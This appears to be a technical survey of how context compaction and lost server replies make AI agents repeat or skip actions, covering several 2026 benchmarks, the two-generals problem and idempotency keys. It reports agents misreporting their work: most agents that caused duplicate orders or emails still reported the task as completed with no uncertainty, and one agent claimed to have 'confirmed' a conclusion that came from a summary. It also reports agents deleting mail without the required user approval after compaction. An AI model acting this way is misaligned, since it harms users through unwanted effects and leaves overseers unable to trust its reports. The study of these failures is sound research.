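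*Context compaction* means replacing a long history with something shorter. Length is a problem even when the history still fits in the context window, because a model's reasoning tends to get worse as its input grows. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code compact their histories. When the input passes a threshold, a model summarizes the history and the agent continues from the summary. The full transcript usually stays in storage, but going back to it for every request would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that summarizing 800,000 tokens of history from scratch would cost 13 dollars at Claude Fable 5 prices and take about 26 minutes. Agents therefore build each later summary on the one before.

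### A summary written before the question

Tirmazi and colleagues model one round of compaction as a game. The history is a collection of items X, which a condenser turns into a message of at most B bits. A question q arrives only after the message is written, and an interpreter has to answer it from the message and q alone. In practice, the condenser is the model call that writes the summary, and the interpreter is a later call that reads it.

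This summarization problem is the same as a standard problem in communication theory. Alice knows X and may send Bob one message. Bob knows the question q and must use the message to answer it. The condenser is Alice's strategy and the interpreter is Bob's, so the shortest summary that keeps the error below a given level is exactly as long as the shortest message that does. Known lower bounds on the length of Alice's message therefore apply to every summarizer. Tirmazi and colleagues also show that some questions need a longer summary if the agent may only keep or drop existing items. In their example with n possible items, the summary must be longer by a factor of log₂ n.

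Suppose an agent has tried to send n messages, and somebody may later ask whether any one of them was sent. The summary needs at least n bits for the agent to answer correctly in every case. There are 2ⁿ possible patterns of "sent" and "not sent", so with fewer than n bits, two different patterns must share a summary. They differ on at least one message, and the agent's answer about that message will be wrong for one of them.

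One bit per message is very little, however. A list of several dozen effects, with a name and a time for each, fits on a page. A summary of an ordinary session usually has room for an order, so when one is missing, the likely reason is that the summarizer didn't select it.

Choosing what to keep gets harder as the number of items grows, and a summarizer can fail even when told what kind of question will follow. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens long, and had Anthropic's compaction service summarize it. The prompt specified that every later question would be about whether a given address was on the list. In three runs of 200 questions, half about listed addresses, the error rates were 50.5, 53.5 and 55.5 percent, about the same as guessing. With the full list in its context, the model got 2 percent wrong. The summaries described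 the list in general terms, such as by mentioning its many phishing addresses.

The summaries were also short, at about 14,000 bits, or slightly under one bit per address. By the paper's formula, even an ideal summary of that length would get about a quarter of the questions wrong, and a Bloom filter, a standard compact data structure for such lists, would get about a third wrong. The test covers one service and one unusually demanding list, which is far harder to remember than a single order.

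Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, derive a related bound for any memory fixed before the question arrives. If the correct answer Y carries H(Y | Q) bits of uncertainty given the question Q, and the memory holds only B bits, fewer than the answer requires, the probability of error is at least

(H(Y | Q) − B − 1) / log₂ |𝒴|,

where |𝒴| is the number of possible answers. For a single yes-or-no question this is never positive, so it gives no guarantee of failure. But suppose the agent has to list which of 50 invoices it has sent, and each is equally likely to have gone out. The answer carries 50 bits, so an agent whose memory keeps 20 of them gets the list wrong at least 58 percent of the time. Colaco and Lahjouji attach more importance to whether the agent can fetch back what it dropped than to how cleverly it chose what to keep. They also find that researchers have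 hardly measured repeated compaction, although it is what long-running agents do.

### What summarizers are told to keep

Compaction prompts usually ask for a record of progress. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the Codex prompt, which asks for current progress and remaining steps. Codex's preface to the finished summary includes an instruction to the next model to "avoid duplicating work". *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a computer-use agent that keeps each action together with its result and lists completed and failed work. A timed-out order is neither completed nor failed, so it would have to go under the heading for open items, and the summarizer would have to recognize that it belongs there.

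Other designs focus on the remaining work. In coding tasks, *You don't need long context* (2026) found that the best compactions selected facts for that work, and that accounts of what had happened did less well. An existing order is such a fact, because the agent should not place another, but a summarizer looking for next steps could easily omit it. The prompt in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) puts the user's latest unresolved request first among the pending items and doesn't let the summary mark it complete. This stops an agent from abandoning a half-finished job. But if the agent placed the order just before compaction, the request to order the part may still appear as pending, so whether the agent orders it again depends on the rest of the summary.

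### Agents that lose their place

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) measures how much compaction lowers an agent's success rate, using 200 search, coding and office tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts. The benchmark stops a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and has one of twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The original agent then continues from the summary. It finished 56.7 percent of the tasks on average, and 68.5 percent with summaries by the best model, Claude Opus 5. Each continuation could use only as many actions as the successful run had needed from that point, so some failures may reflect the tight limit more than lost information.

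When a summary left out progress, the agents tended to repeat work until they ran out of actions. When a summary presented tentative evidence as settled, they tended to stop too early. For the part order, an agent that repeats work could buy the part twice, and one that stops too early could fail to buy it.

Compaction did less damage where the environment preserved the work. In search tasks, where most findings existed only in the history, success fell from 52.9 percent for early compaction to 34.6 percent for late compaction. In coding tasks, it rose from 64.0 to 86.1 percent. Chen and colleagues also restarted coding agents with no history and no summary. The agents finished 71.9 percent of the tasks when they started from the files as they stood three quarters of the way through, compared with 15.6 percent when they started from the original files. An agent can reread files it has edited,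 and an accurate order list would help a shopping agent in the same way.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, studied the problem in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which agents can look up earlier information again. They first ran an agent through 147 tasks in full, and it passed fewer as its context limit shrank. To find out why, they took points where a run was about to end, showed the model, MiniMax-M3, the full history, the most recent part of it or a summary, and sampled ten next actions from each. With the tightest limit, the model chose to finish in 66.6 percent of samples from the full history, 77.2 percent from the recent part and 44.6 percent from the summary. The summary made the model less likely to recognize that the work was done, even though it covered more of the past than the recent part did. They didn't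 execute the sampled actions, so the experiment shows a tendency to continue but not what would have followed.

In a further experiment, Min and colleagues had the agent carry out its actions in simulated apps. They restored the same app state at 590 points where compaction had occurred and ran 4,640 continuations of up to five actions, some with the recent history intact and some with the new summary. Per 100 continuations, the summary led to about 11 more blocked or failed first actions than the intact history did, and about 3 more first actions that exactly repeated an earlier call. The difference in repeats was larger at the second action. The repeats include harmless lookups as well as writes, so their number doesn't measure duplicated effects.

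A summary can also reverse a conclusion. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, examined a coding session in which an agent worked out how to modify a program's copy function, then told the user after compaction that this was impossible. They reran the session from just before that compaction. With compaction switched off, the agent followed its original plan in all 15 runs. With the coding tool's default summary, it did so in 13 of 35. Woolford's method, which keeps the agent's visible messages word for word, raised this to 24 of 35. Of the 35 default summaries, 26 stated flatly that the plan could not work. Some agents then treated this as their own finding, and one wrote that it had "confirmed" it earlier.

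The researchers chose this session because compaction had gone wrong in it, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often such reversals happen. In these runs, the claim in the summary also had no clear link to whether the agent followed its plan. The researchers measured the outcome by the code the agent committed, which included no outside effects such as orders or messages.

### When the memory is good

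Some summaries keep nearly everything the agent needs. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,514 data-analysis tasks, with and without a short working memory that the agent rewrote after every step. The memory had places for the goal, finished work, computed values with their evidence, and open items. In one of the five benchmarks, most models kept 92 to 100 percent of their computed values after each rewrite. Averaged over all tasks, this compaction changed accuracy by at most two percentage points in each of the study's three groups of models. Even when an agent compacts its memory after every step, which is as often as it can, it need not lose important information if the memory's format has a place for it.

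The agents still repeated actions. In that benchmark, 42 percent of GPT-5.5's runs with compaction reached 100 or more model calls, while none of its runs without compaction did. On one question, GPT-5.5 had recorded its answer by the ninth call, then took about 300 more actions to verify it. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, 81 percent of repeated actions rechecked a value that was still in memory. Repeating a calculation wastes money, but an agent that similarly doubted a recorded order might place it again. A complete record prevents a duplicate order only if the agent relies on the record or rechecks with actions that change nothing.

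### Measured effects

Few experiments connect an agent's memory to changes it made, but *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) does. It used a test mailbox in which the agent needed the user's approval to delete anything, a set-up based on an inbox deletion reported in February 2026. The scripted user never approved a deletion. No session contained one before compaction, but 30 of 100 continuations did afterwards. Restoring the rule after compaction reduced the number to 13, so losing the rule explains only some of the deletions. These completed deletions are unwanted side effects, but not duplicates.

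Duplicates appear in tests that interrupt an agent and restart it. *Nexus* (2026), which proposes a system for running agents, tested a crash just after an outside service had committed a step. Without a durable record, the agent duplicated 18 steps over six runs. In *Resume Means Resume* (2026), by contrast, an agent charged a customer once and did not repeat the charge after a new process restored its saved session. That was a single live trial, but the result is what one would expect if the restored history is enough to prevent duplicates.

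Agents also repeat writes after an ordinary programming error. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) studies agents that write a block of code containing several calls to outside services. If the third call fails, the first two have already taken effect, but the agent receives only an error. In 70.6 percent of such cases, the agent rewrote the code and issued the completed writes again. It could have found those writes by querying the service before running the new code.

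## Lost replies: what checking can and cannot settle

When the agent places the part order, the browser sends a request, and the shop's server commits the order to its database and then replies. If the server crashes after committing but before replying, or the network loses the reply, the order exists but the browser reports a timeout.

The browser reports the same timeout whether the network lost the request or the request is still in flight, because in both cases it has received nothing. An error message may not help either. A server that commits the order and then fails while building the confirmation page may send the same "HTTP 500" error as a server that failed before doing anything.

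### The two generals

More confirmations do not remove the doubt. Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published the argument in 1975, using two groups of gangsters as the example, and Jim Gray gave the problem its military name in 1978. Two generals camp on opposite hills and will win only if they attack together, but the enemy may capture the messengers they send each other. A general who proposes an attack at dawn needs a confirmation before attacking. The other general then needs to know that the confirmation arrived, and so on.

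*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, by Halpern and Moses (1990), connects this problem to *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. They prove that a group cannot attain common knowledge when communication is not guaranteed. *Common knowledge revisited* restates the consequence that, if the generals would not attack without any communication, they never attack under any correct protocol.

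Suppose some protocol leads both generals to attack only after a certain number of messages. The sender of the last message to arrive can't tell whether it arrived, so the sender attacks either way. A correct protocol never lets one general attack alone, so the other must also attack without that message. The message was therefore unnecessary, and the same reasoning removes the one before it. Eventually no messages are left and the generals still attack, which contradicts the assumption that they attack only after exchanging messages.

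The part order requires less than this, only that there is exactly one order in the end. The agent and the shop don't have to act at the same moment, and the shop doesn't need to know whether the agent has heard from it. The generals' problem therefore doesn't make exactly-once orders impossible, although whoever sends the last message can never be sure it arrived.

### Real actions

The doubt would matter less if the agent could undo any attempt it was unsure about. In 1981, Gray divided a system's actions into three kinds. A system need not undo *unprotected* actions, such as writing to a temporary file. It can and must undo *protected* actions, such as ordinary database writes, if their transaction aborts. Nobody can undo *real* actions, such as operating a cash dispenser or an airplane wing. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Gray added the examples of drilling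 a hole in metal and firing a missile, for which people can only compensate.

Gray also counts committing a transaction as a real action. Once the order is committed, the shop's database can no longer discard it, and the lost reply leaves the agent unsure whether the commit happened.

Repeating a real action can be as harmful as failing to undo it. If a cash dispenser loses power while paying out, it may be unable to determine on restarting whether the customer has the money. Paying again might give out the money twice, and not paying might leave the customer with nothing.

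One remedy is to make operations *idempotent*, so that doing one several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a basket's quantity to one is idempotent, but adding one to the quantity is not. Pat Helland's 2012 article on idempotence, which Li cites, applies this property to messages between services. Any message may arrive more than once, so the receiver must handle repeats safely.

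### Five outcomes

To test agents on such failures, Li built LIMBO, a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. It uses five *outcome states* to describe what really happened to a request.

| Outcome state | What happened | What the agent first receives | Suitable recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | the request never executes | timeout or error | check, then send again |
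| Committed | it executed, but the reply was lost or wrong | timeout or error | check, then stop |
| Late | it executes after the agent stops waiting | timeout | repeat with the same key, or wait and ask a person |
| Partial | only part of a batch executed | timeout | check, then send the missing items |
| Duplicated | it executed more than once | success | none afterwards; the first request needed a key |

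Duplicates can occur even when the agent makes no mistake. Some message systems resend a message until they receive confirmation, so a lost confirmation can cause a second delivery. The agent receives an ordinary success message and has no reason to check.

Li calls two outcome states s and s′ *observation-equivalent* for a response o if

P(o | s) = P(o | s′)

and every read made before the request's effect becomes visible returns the same result in both states. A timeout is equivalent in this sense under absent, committed and late. How long the equivalence lasts depends on when the effect becomes visible. An up-to-date order list separates "committed" from the other two at once, but it can't distinguish "late" from "absent" until the order is created.

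### The same now or the same throughout

*FinalityBench* contains 45 "twin pairs" of payment cases that look the same at one moment but not throughout. In each case, a merchant has asked to collect an authorized payment, and the outcome is pending. One payment will settle and the other will fail permanently, so the merchant should eventually ship the goods only in the first case.

When the agent takes over, the payment processor, ledger, order system and bank show the same records for both twins, apart from case identifiers. If the agent queries the authoritative record directly, it gets "unknown" for both because neither outcome exists yet. The benchmark checks this equality under all five of the evaluation's random seeds.

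That check covers a single snapshot. The twins are not equivalent in the stronger sense of matching under every sequence of actions, because the direct query returns different answers once the outcomes exist. The paper leaves open whether an agent could tell them apart earlier, perhaps by reading the systems in a different order or repeating the payment request under its original key. Ruling that out would require searching every permitted sequence of actions that ends before either outcome exists.

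Even the snapshot was difficult to get right. A settlement notifies four systems and a failure notifies only one, so an early version of the simulator drew different random numbers for the twins. The different draws changed message delays elsewhere and made the twins look different. Only one of the 45 pairs was valid, after an average of 47 attempts to find a suitable seed. Once the random draws no longer depended on the hidden outcome, every pair worked on the first attempt.

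An agent that has to ship or refuse immediately can't do better than guess which of the two identical-looking states it is in. Waiting, when possible, removes the need to guess and may be the best first move in both states.

### Why checking cannot guarantee one order

Li's first proposition concerns an agent that checks before retrying. Suppose a request times out at time t₀. In the absent world, the request never executes, and in the late world, it executes at t₀ + δ. Reads may lag behind the service's true records by λ. The agent's policy may involve chance but can use only what the agent observes.

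The proposition states that if the policy is certain to complete the task within time T in the absent world, it is certain to cause a duplicate in the late world whenever δ > T + λ. The proof has four steps:

1. In the absent world, the original request never executes, so the agent can complete the task only by sending another. It does so no later than t₀ + T.
2. In the late world, the original takes effect at t₀ + δ, and no read shows it until t₀ + δ + λ. Before then, every read returns the same result as in the absent world.
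3. Since δ is greater than T + λ, the agent has to send the second request before any read can reveal the difference. The policy has the same information in both worlds, so it sends the second request in the late world too.
4. The original request then also takes effect, and there are two orders.

Suppose the shopping agent allows itself ten minutes to finish, and the shop's order list runs two minutes behind. If the first request spends 15 minutes in a queue, the agent will find the list empty however often it checks. It orders again within its ten minutes, and at least five minutes later the first request creates another order. The empty list correctly showed that no order existed yet, but the agent needed to know whether its first request would ever create one.

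In one of Li's recorded runs, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on a simulated LinkedIn and received a timeout. It checked the list of posts, published again, checked once more and reported that it had finished. The original post then appeared 90 simulated seconds after the first attempt.

The proof still works under a slightly weaker condition, that the agent sends its second request before the first becomes visible (δ + λ > T). The reasoning also covers policies that sometimes give up. If a policy orders again within ten minutes in 80 percent of absent worlds, it also does so in 80 percent of sufficiently late ones, and each of those second orders is a duplicate.

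The result depends on several assumptions:

- Repeating the write has a further effect, and the service does not accept an idempotency key for it.
- The agent has no known upper limit on how long a request can stay in flight.
- Its reads can't show that a request is pending, and nobody else tells it.
- Sending the request again is the only way to complete the task if the original never executes.
- A duplicate still counts if the agent later cancels or refunds it.

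The third assumption would not hold if a shop showed "one order processing" or let staff check the queue. The agent can also avoid the duplicate by stopping and reporting that it doesn't know whether the order exists, but then it might not complete the task.

### How a read-back misleads

A *read-back* that finds the order proves that the order exists, provided the agent hasn't mistaken an older order for it. An empty result is much weaker evidence. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) describes three situations that can produce the same "not found" result: the original attempt may have ended without executing, may still be pending, or may have committed without yet appearing where the agent checked.

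The last case is common in systems with *eventual consistency*, where copies of the data may differ for a while but should match once all updates have reached them. A search index is often such a copy. In LIMBO, the list of recent support tickets is always current, but the ticket search can run two minutes behind. An agent that has just created a ticket may therefore find it in the list but not in the search results. The folder of sent emails can also lag by two minutes, and one social platform's list of posts can lag by three.

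The lag changes the earlier calculation for the part order, in which an up-to-date but empty list reduced the probability that a second press would cause a duplicate from 0.5 to 0.286. Suppose the list misses half of all orders already placed. The probability of seeing an empty list is then 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.85, where the terms stand for no order, an order placed but missing from the list, and a request in flight. The probability that no order exists or is on its way is 0.5 / 0.85 = 0.588, so the check reduces the risk of a duplicate only from 0.5 to 0.412.

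An empty result can also come from the query itself. LIMBO's search tools return a record only if it contains every word in the query, so one misremembered word can hide a ticket that is already in the index.

Some services offer no way to check. One of LIMBO's social platforms has no list of posts, so an agent whose post times out has to ask a person, leave the matter unresolved or guess. Having no list can be safer than having a misleading one. Li found fewer duplicates where agents had no read-back, because they usually asked the simulated operator.

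According to Liu and colleagues, a retry is justified only if a valid key prevents a second effect or the evidence rules out every possibility except that the original attempt has ended and had no effect. If an order might already exist or be pending, a retry without such a key is unjustified because it could create a second order.

| Choice after "not found" | Original ended without effect | Original still pending | Order exists but is not yet visible |
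|---|---|---|---|
| Order again with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Order again without that key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not order again | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that orders again without the key may still end up with one order. That retry is unjustified under the rule, because the same decision on the same evidence would have caused a duplicate in the other two worlds. To justify the retry with a lookup, the agent would need a service that reports pending attempts separately and returns "not executed" only when the original attempt can no longer take effect.

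### When waiting works

Waiting solves the problem if the agent knows a limit Δ on how long a request can remain in flight after the timeout. The agent waits until t₀ + Δ + λ and then checks. By then, any order the request was going to create should be visible, so an empty result means the agent can safely try again.

The agent has to allow for both delays. If an email can leave up to 90 seconds after the timeout and then take up to 120 seconds to appear in the sent folder, the agent must wait 210 seconds after the timeout before checking. If it waits only for the folder's documented lag of 120 seconds, it may check up to 90 seconds too early.

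When the limit is short, waiting adds little time. In one of Li's tests, requests took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent them. A policy with an assumed limit of 60 seconds achieved exactly-once results in only 43 percent of episodes. Raising the assumed limit to 120 seconds increased this to 99 percent and lengthened the average episode from 2.9 to 3.8 simulated minutes. But few services publish such a limit, and none of LIMBO's do.

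Long and variable delays make waiting more expensive. In another test, Li drew delays between 40 seconds and two hours from a log-uniform distribution, in which each doubling of the delay is equally likely. The probability that a wait of Δ seconds is long enough is then

ln(Δ / 40) / ln(7200 / 40).

Each doubling of the wait covers only another 13 percent of delays. Five minutes covers 39 percent and an hour covers 87 percent, although an hour covered 82 percent in the cases Li tested. The policy that assumed a one-hour limit reached 84 percent exactly-once success, and its episodes lasted 50 simulated minutes on average. A two-hour wait would cover every delay because this distribution ends at two hours, but no fixed wait would be enough if delays had no upper limit.

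Waiting also doesn't help when a record will never receive its update. In one kind of *FinalityBench* case, a payment settles but the messages to the processor and the order system are lost, so those two records stay wrong. In the paper's example, a direct query reveals the settlement three minutes after the agent takes over, and the bank statement shows it a minute later. The agent has to choose the right source to check, as well as the right time.

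In other cases, the payment's outcome arrives only after the deadline for shipping the goods. In these, a hand-written policy that refused to ship without a definite answer lost an average of 245 dollars per case compared with a reference policy that knew the outcome in advance.

### Repeating a request with one key

An *idempotency key* lets the agent repeat its request without first finding out what happened. The agent chooses an identifier for this one purchase and sends it with the original request. If the shop has no record of the key, it creates the order, saves the key and the result, and replies. If the key is already in its records, the shop only returns the saved result.

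Suppose the agent retries with the same key while its original request is still in flight, and the retry arrives first and creates the order. When the original arrives, the shop finds that the key has already been used and does nothing more. If the original had already created the order, the retry would return the missing confirmation. The agent may never learn which request created the order, but it doesn't need to, because there is only one order either way.

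Li's second proposition states that repeating the request with the same key until the service acknowledges it produces exactly one effect in all five outcome states. The service executes the request at most once because every copy carries the same key, and at least once because the agent keeps sending it until the service acknowledges it. For a partial batch, the service must also resume where it stopped.

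The service has to handle the key correctly. The software-design guide *Pattern: Idempotent Consumer* describes a receiver that records the identifiers of processed messages in its database and discards repeats. The shop should commit the key and the order in one transaction. If it crashed after saving only the order, a retry would create a second order. If it crashed after saving only the key, a retry might return a confirmation for an order that didn't exist. If two copies of a request arrive together, the shop must not treat both as new.

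The guarantee also has limits that the agent or its developers need to know:

- The original request must carry the key. Liu and colleagues point out that a key added only to the retry can't protect an original that had none.
- The retry must use the same key for the same operation and details. In LIMBO's billing service, an old key with a new amount produces an error.
- The service must still remember the key when any copy arrives. The service in *RetryBench* keeps keys for 24 hours, so a copy delayed beyond that could count as a new request.
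- The service must eventually reply. If the shop stays offline, repeated requests are harmless but the agent can't complete the task.

Changing a request's key removes its protection against duplicates, even if the rest of the request is identical. In *FinalityBench*, where the key is a payment reference, an agent can resubmit a payment request under its original reference or a new one, and the two calls look the same when the agent makes them. Reusing the original reference has no effect if the first payment has settled. If the agent uses a new reference and the first payment settles, the customer pays twice.

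The key also prevents duplicates only at the service that enforces it. If the shop passes the charge to a separate payment processor without a key, a reply lost between the two can still lead to a second charge. Many services don't accept keys. In LIMBO's standard version, which Li thinks may be more generous than many real services, only two of the eleven kinds of write that need a key accept one. For the other nine, the agent has to check, wait, ask a person or accept the risk of a duplicate.

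## How tested agents behave when the outcome is unknown

When a reply is lost, an agent can check, wait, ask a person, resend the request or take no further action. In experiments published between August and November 2026, some agents often created duplicates, while others rarely did but left required work undone.

Li ran the largest experiment, which covers 25,930 episodes in LIMBO. An episode is one agent's attempt at one task, such as billing customers for an invoice or announcing a software release. The tasks come from twelve templates. LIMBO attaches a fault to one chosen write, where the request reaches the simulated service. A grading program then counts duplicates in a ledger of every effect the services committed.

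The user is unavailable during the task, but the agent can ask a simulated operator, who replies after 15 simulated minutes. The operator knows what happened to every write that returned an error. Each task ends with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once. When the agent finishes, it files a report with a status and a list of any operations it is unsure about.

### Duplicates by model and fault

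In the main comparison, nine models ran inside the same simple program. For each kind of fault, the table gives the percentage of episodes with a duplicate. The first column of figures combines lost replies, misleading "HTTP 500" errors and partly executed batches, all of which an immediate read-back can usually resolve.

| Model | Faults a read-back can resolve | Late commit | Repeated delivery |
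|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 25 | 74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 46 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 65 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 68 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 | 59 | 74 |
| Grok 4.7 | 11 | 72 | 75 |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43 | 70 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21 | 71 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83 | 84 | 85 |

Li counts the first six as frontier models. When a service executed a write and only the reply was lost, these six duplicated it in 0.5 percent of episodes, because they nearly always checked before sending it again. MAI-Code 1.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 18 percent. Misleading errors led to more duplicates, in 8 percent of episodes for the frontier models and 47 percent for the two weaker ones. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini received an error for an email that had already gone out, sent it again without checking and reported that it had finished. GPT-4.1 completed only 87 percent of its planned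 episodes, so Li leaves it out of the combined figures.

Checking before retrying helped much less with late commits, where the frontier models caused duplicates in 56 percent of episodes. Agents typically checked too early, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in the LinkedIn run described earlier. Some agents waited before retrying, but all 123 that waited at least a minute still caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them allowed for a list's documented lag but not for the time the request spent in flight. Of the 84 late-commit episodes in which the agent never resent the request, 99 percent ended with exactly one effect.

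With repeated delivery, the frontier models' rate was 74 percent and hardly varied among them. No error prompts the agent to check, so the rate depends mostly on how many of LIMBO's writes accept a key or are harmless to repeat.

All these percentages describe episodes in which the test deliberately introduced a fault. Without a fault, agents caused no duplicates. When the request had never executed, they completed the task in 99 percent of episodes and duplicated in 0.6 percent, so they weren't avoiding duplicates simply by refusing to act. Estimating how often duplicates would occur in practice would also require knowing how often real services delay or repeat requests. For example, if one write in a thousand were a late commit and agents duplicated 56 percent of those, there would be about one duplicate in every 1,800 writes.

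The small number of templates also makes the figures for individual models imprecise. The 95 percent interval for late commits runs from 13 to 42 percent for GPT-6 Astra and from 51 to 82 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Those two models differ clearly, but most models next to each other in the table don't.

LIMBO takes its matched pairs of worlds from Shengyao Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026), which gives agents the same timeout whether or not a hidden commit occurred. According to Li, Sun tested five models on 81 software-engineering templates, and the models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key. LIMBO's frontier models retried blindly much less often, but LIMBO's agents usually had something to look up or someone to ask.

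### A misleading list can be worse than none

The frontier models duplicated fewer writes on the one LIMBO platform that has no list of posts than on services where they could check for the original write. The figures below cover all faults in which the original write took effect, including late commits but excluding repeated delivery.

| What the service offers for the write | Episodes with a duplicate |
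|---|---|
| A key | 1.5% |
| No key, but an up-to-date list | 28% |
| No key, and a list that lags | 31% |
| No key and no list | 13% |

When the agents had no list, they asked the operator in 87 percent of these episodes. When they had one, they checked it in 96 percent of episodes if it was up to date and 89 percent if it lagged, then acted on what it showed. If the list was empty, they were confident enough to send the request again. Lag itself also raised the duplicate rate when only the reply was lost and the agent checked the list before retrying, from 0.8 percent with up-to-date lists to 13.4 percent with lagging ones.

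The result depends on the operator, which in LIMBO always tells the truth and takes 15 minutes to reply. By then, a request delayed by 90 seconds has already taken effect. When Li ran a version in which the operator never replied, the duplicate rate across all services was 26 percent, compared with 28 percent on the same episodes with a working operator, so agents without an answer did not generally duplicate more. But the low figure for writes without a list comes from a single simulated platform and does not justify removing order lists from services.

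### Keys on every write

LIMBO's standard services accept keys for only a few kinds of write. Li built a second version in which every write that could create a duplicate accepts one, and described the new parameter in the tools' documentation. Four models used this version with no other change. They attached keys in 98 percent of faulted episodes, and their overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. The rate fell from 61 to 9 percent for late commits and from 74 to 7 percent for repeated delivery.

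The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. Among late-commit retries in this version, 432 reused the original request's key, and none caused a duplicate. Another 56 followed requests that had no key, and 68 percent of them caused duplicates. In the last two, the agent made up a new key, in one case by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused duplicates. Software that attached keys automatically raised exactly-once success to 99 percent.

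Li added this experiment after registering the study's original plan, so it is exploratory. The comparison is still strong evidence that the keys caused the improvement, because the tasks, faults and models were the same in both versions. But the simulated services enforce every key perfectly, and a real shop's software may not.

Other attempts to make retries safe have achieved less. *UndoBench* (2026) compared ways of recovering from faults in 2,880 pairs of trials. Agents completed 83.5 percent of tasks without a fault but 39.0 percent with one. A recovery method based on idempotency caused duplicates in 45.4 percent of trials, compared with 53.3 percent for naive retrying. LIMBO's much larger drop occurred when the service honored idempotency keys and the agent sent them from the start, so it shouldn't be taken as typical of all methods described as idempotent.

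### Retries the agent never sees

Developers often put software between an agent and its tools, and some of it resends failed requests automatically. When Li added a common kind that retries up to three times, exactly-once success fell from 72 to 50 percent. The software resends after a timeout without checking whether the first request went through, so if only the reply was lost, it repeats the action. This happens before the model receives any sign of a problem, so a better model could not prevent it.

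Li also tested a more careful layer, the guard, which attaches keys where a service accepts them. If the agent repeats a write whose outcome is unknown, the guard looks for the original and sends the repeat only if it finds nothing. It also rechecks after any documented lag and blocks repeats of writes that nobody can check. On the standard services, the guard raised MAI-Code 1.1 Flash's exactly-once success from 59 to 76 percent but left Claude Opus 5.5 at 77 percent, since that model was already checking.

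The guard made GPT-6 Sol worse at handling late commits. It added a note to failed calls that it would verify before any identical retry. Without the guard, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 12 percent of late-commit episodes and checked and then retried in 59 percent. With the guard, the model asked in 3 percent and checked and then retried in 88 percent. Neither the guard nor the model could detect a request in flight, and duplicates rose from 50 to 71 percent.

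Li argues that the promise of verification replaced the model's own, more cautious behavior. This fits the change in the model's behavior, although Li tested the guard without the note on other models. A developer could avoid the risk by attaching keys without telling the model, or by telling it that the outcome is unknown without offering to verify it.

The harness, the program that runs a model and passes on its tool calls, had little effect on the duplicate rate. With the same models and faults, the rate was 26 percent in Li's simple harness and 27 to 30 percent in Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI. Li restricted those three to LIMBO's tools and gave them the same opening instructions, which removed some of their usual differences.

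### Without the "exactly once" sentence

Li removed the instruction to place exactly one order, however many timeouts occur, from the tasks given to six models and reran the same episodes. Few people include that instruction when they ask an agent to order a part.

| Kind of fault | Duplicates with the sentence | Duplicates without it |
|---|---|---|
| A read-back can resolve it | 12% | 22% |
| Late commit | 58% | 71% |
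| Repeated delivery | 74% | 75% |

For faults that a read-back can resolve, most of the change came from the weaker models, whose duplication rate rose from 29 to 51 percent, while the rate for the frontier models in this test rose from 4 to 7 percent. The main results therefore probably understate how often agents, especially cheaper ones, would duplicate actions when following ordinary instructions. This test was also added to the plan later, but each episode had an exact counterpart that included the sentence.

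Information about the tools also mattered. When Li deleted the statements about how far each list lags, duplicates rose from 22 to 34 percent in a matched set of 216 episodes. Adding a warning that a write was not idempotent did not reduce duplicates. Frontier models could mostly recognize without a warning that a timeout may hide a success, but they had no information about a particular service's delays unless it was provided.

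### What the agents reported

In the main comparison, the agent reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate. In 80 percent, it also listed no operation as uncertain. A reader of those reports would have had no reason to look for a second charge or a repeated email.

Only some of these reports are careless. After a repeated delivery, the agent has seen only a success message and has no uncertainty to declare. But an agent that resends a request after a timeout has evidence that the original might still arrive, so it could have listed the operation as uncertain.

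The agents also showed no sign of taking more care when they couldn't undo a mistake. After an ambiguous reply, they repeated irreversible writes, such as emails, without checking in 9.6 percent of episodes, compared with 6.3 percent for reversible ones. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

### When agents stop too early

*AGIBenchmark*, published in November 2026, shows a different failure. When the agent first performs a designated operation, such as booking a train or submitting a refund, the tool returns "submitted", "pending" or "processing" instead of an error, with a message that the result is not yet confirmed. The operation has taken effect in one hidden world but not in the other. The agent can find out which by looking up the bookings or refunds, and any further attempt behaves normally.

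Fifteen open-weight models attempted twelve such tasks. Each model did each task once in each hidden world and once with an ordinary reply, giving 180 episodes per condition.

| Reply and hidden outcome | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 70 of 180 |
| Ambiguous reply, operation took effect | 67 of 180 |
| Ambiguous reply, operation did not take effect | 14 of 180 |

An agent that always treated "submitted" as success would do about as well as usual when the operation had taken effect and would always fail when it had not. The tested agents' totals are close to this pattern. A test that included only operations that took effect would have shown almost no problem.

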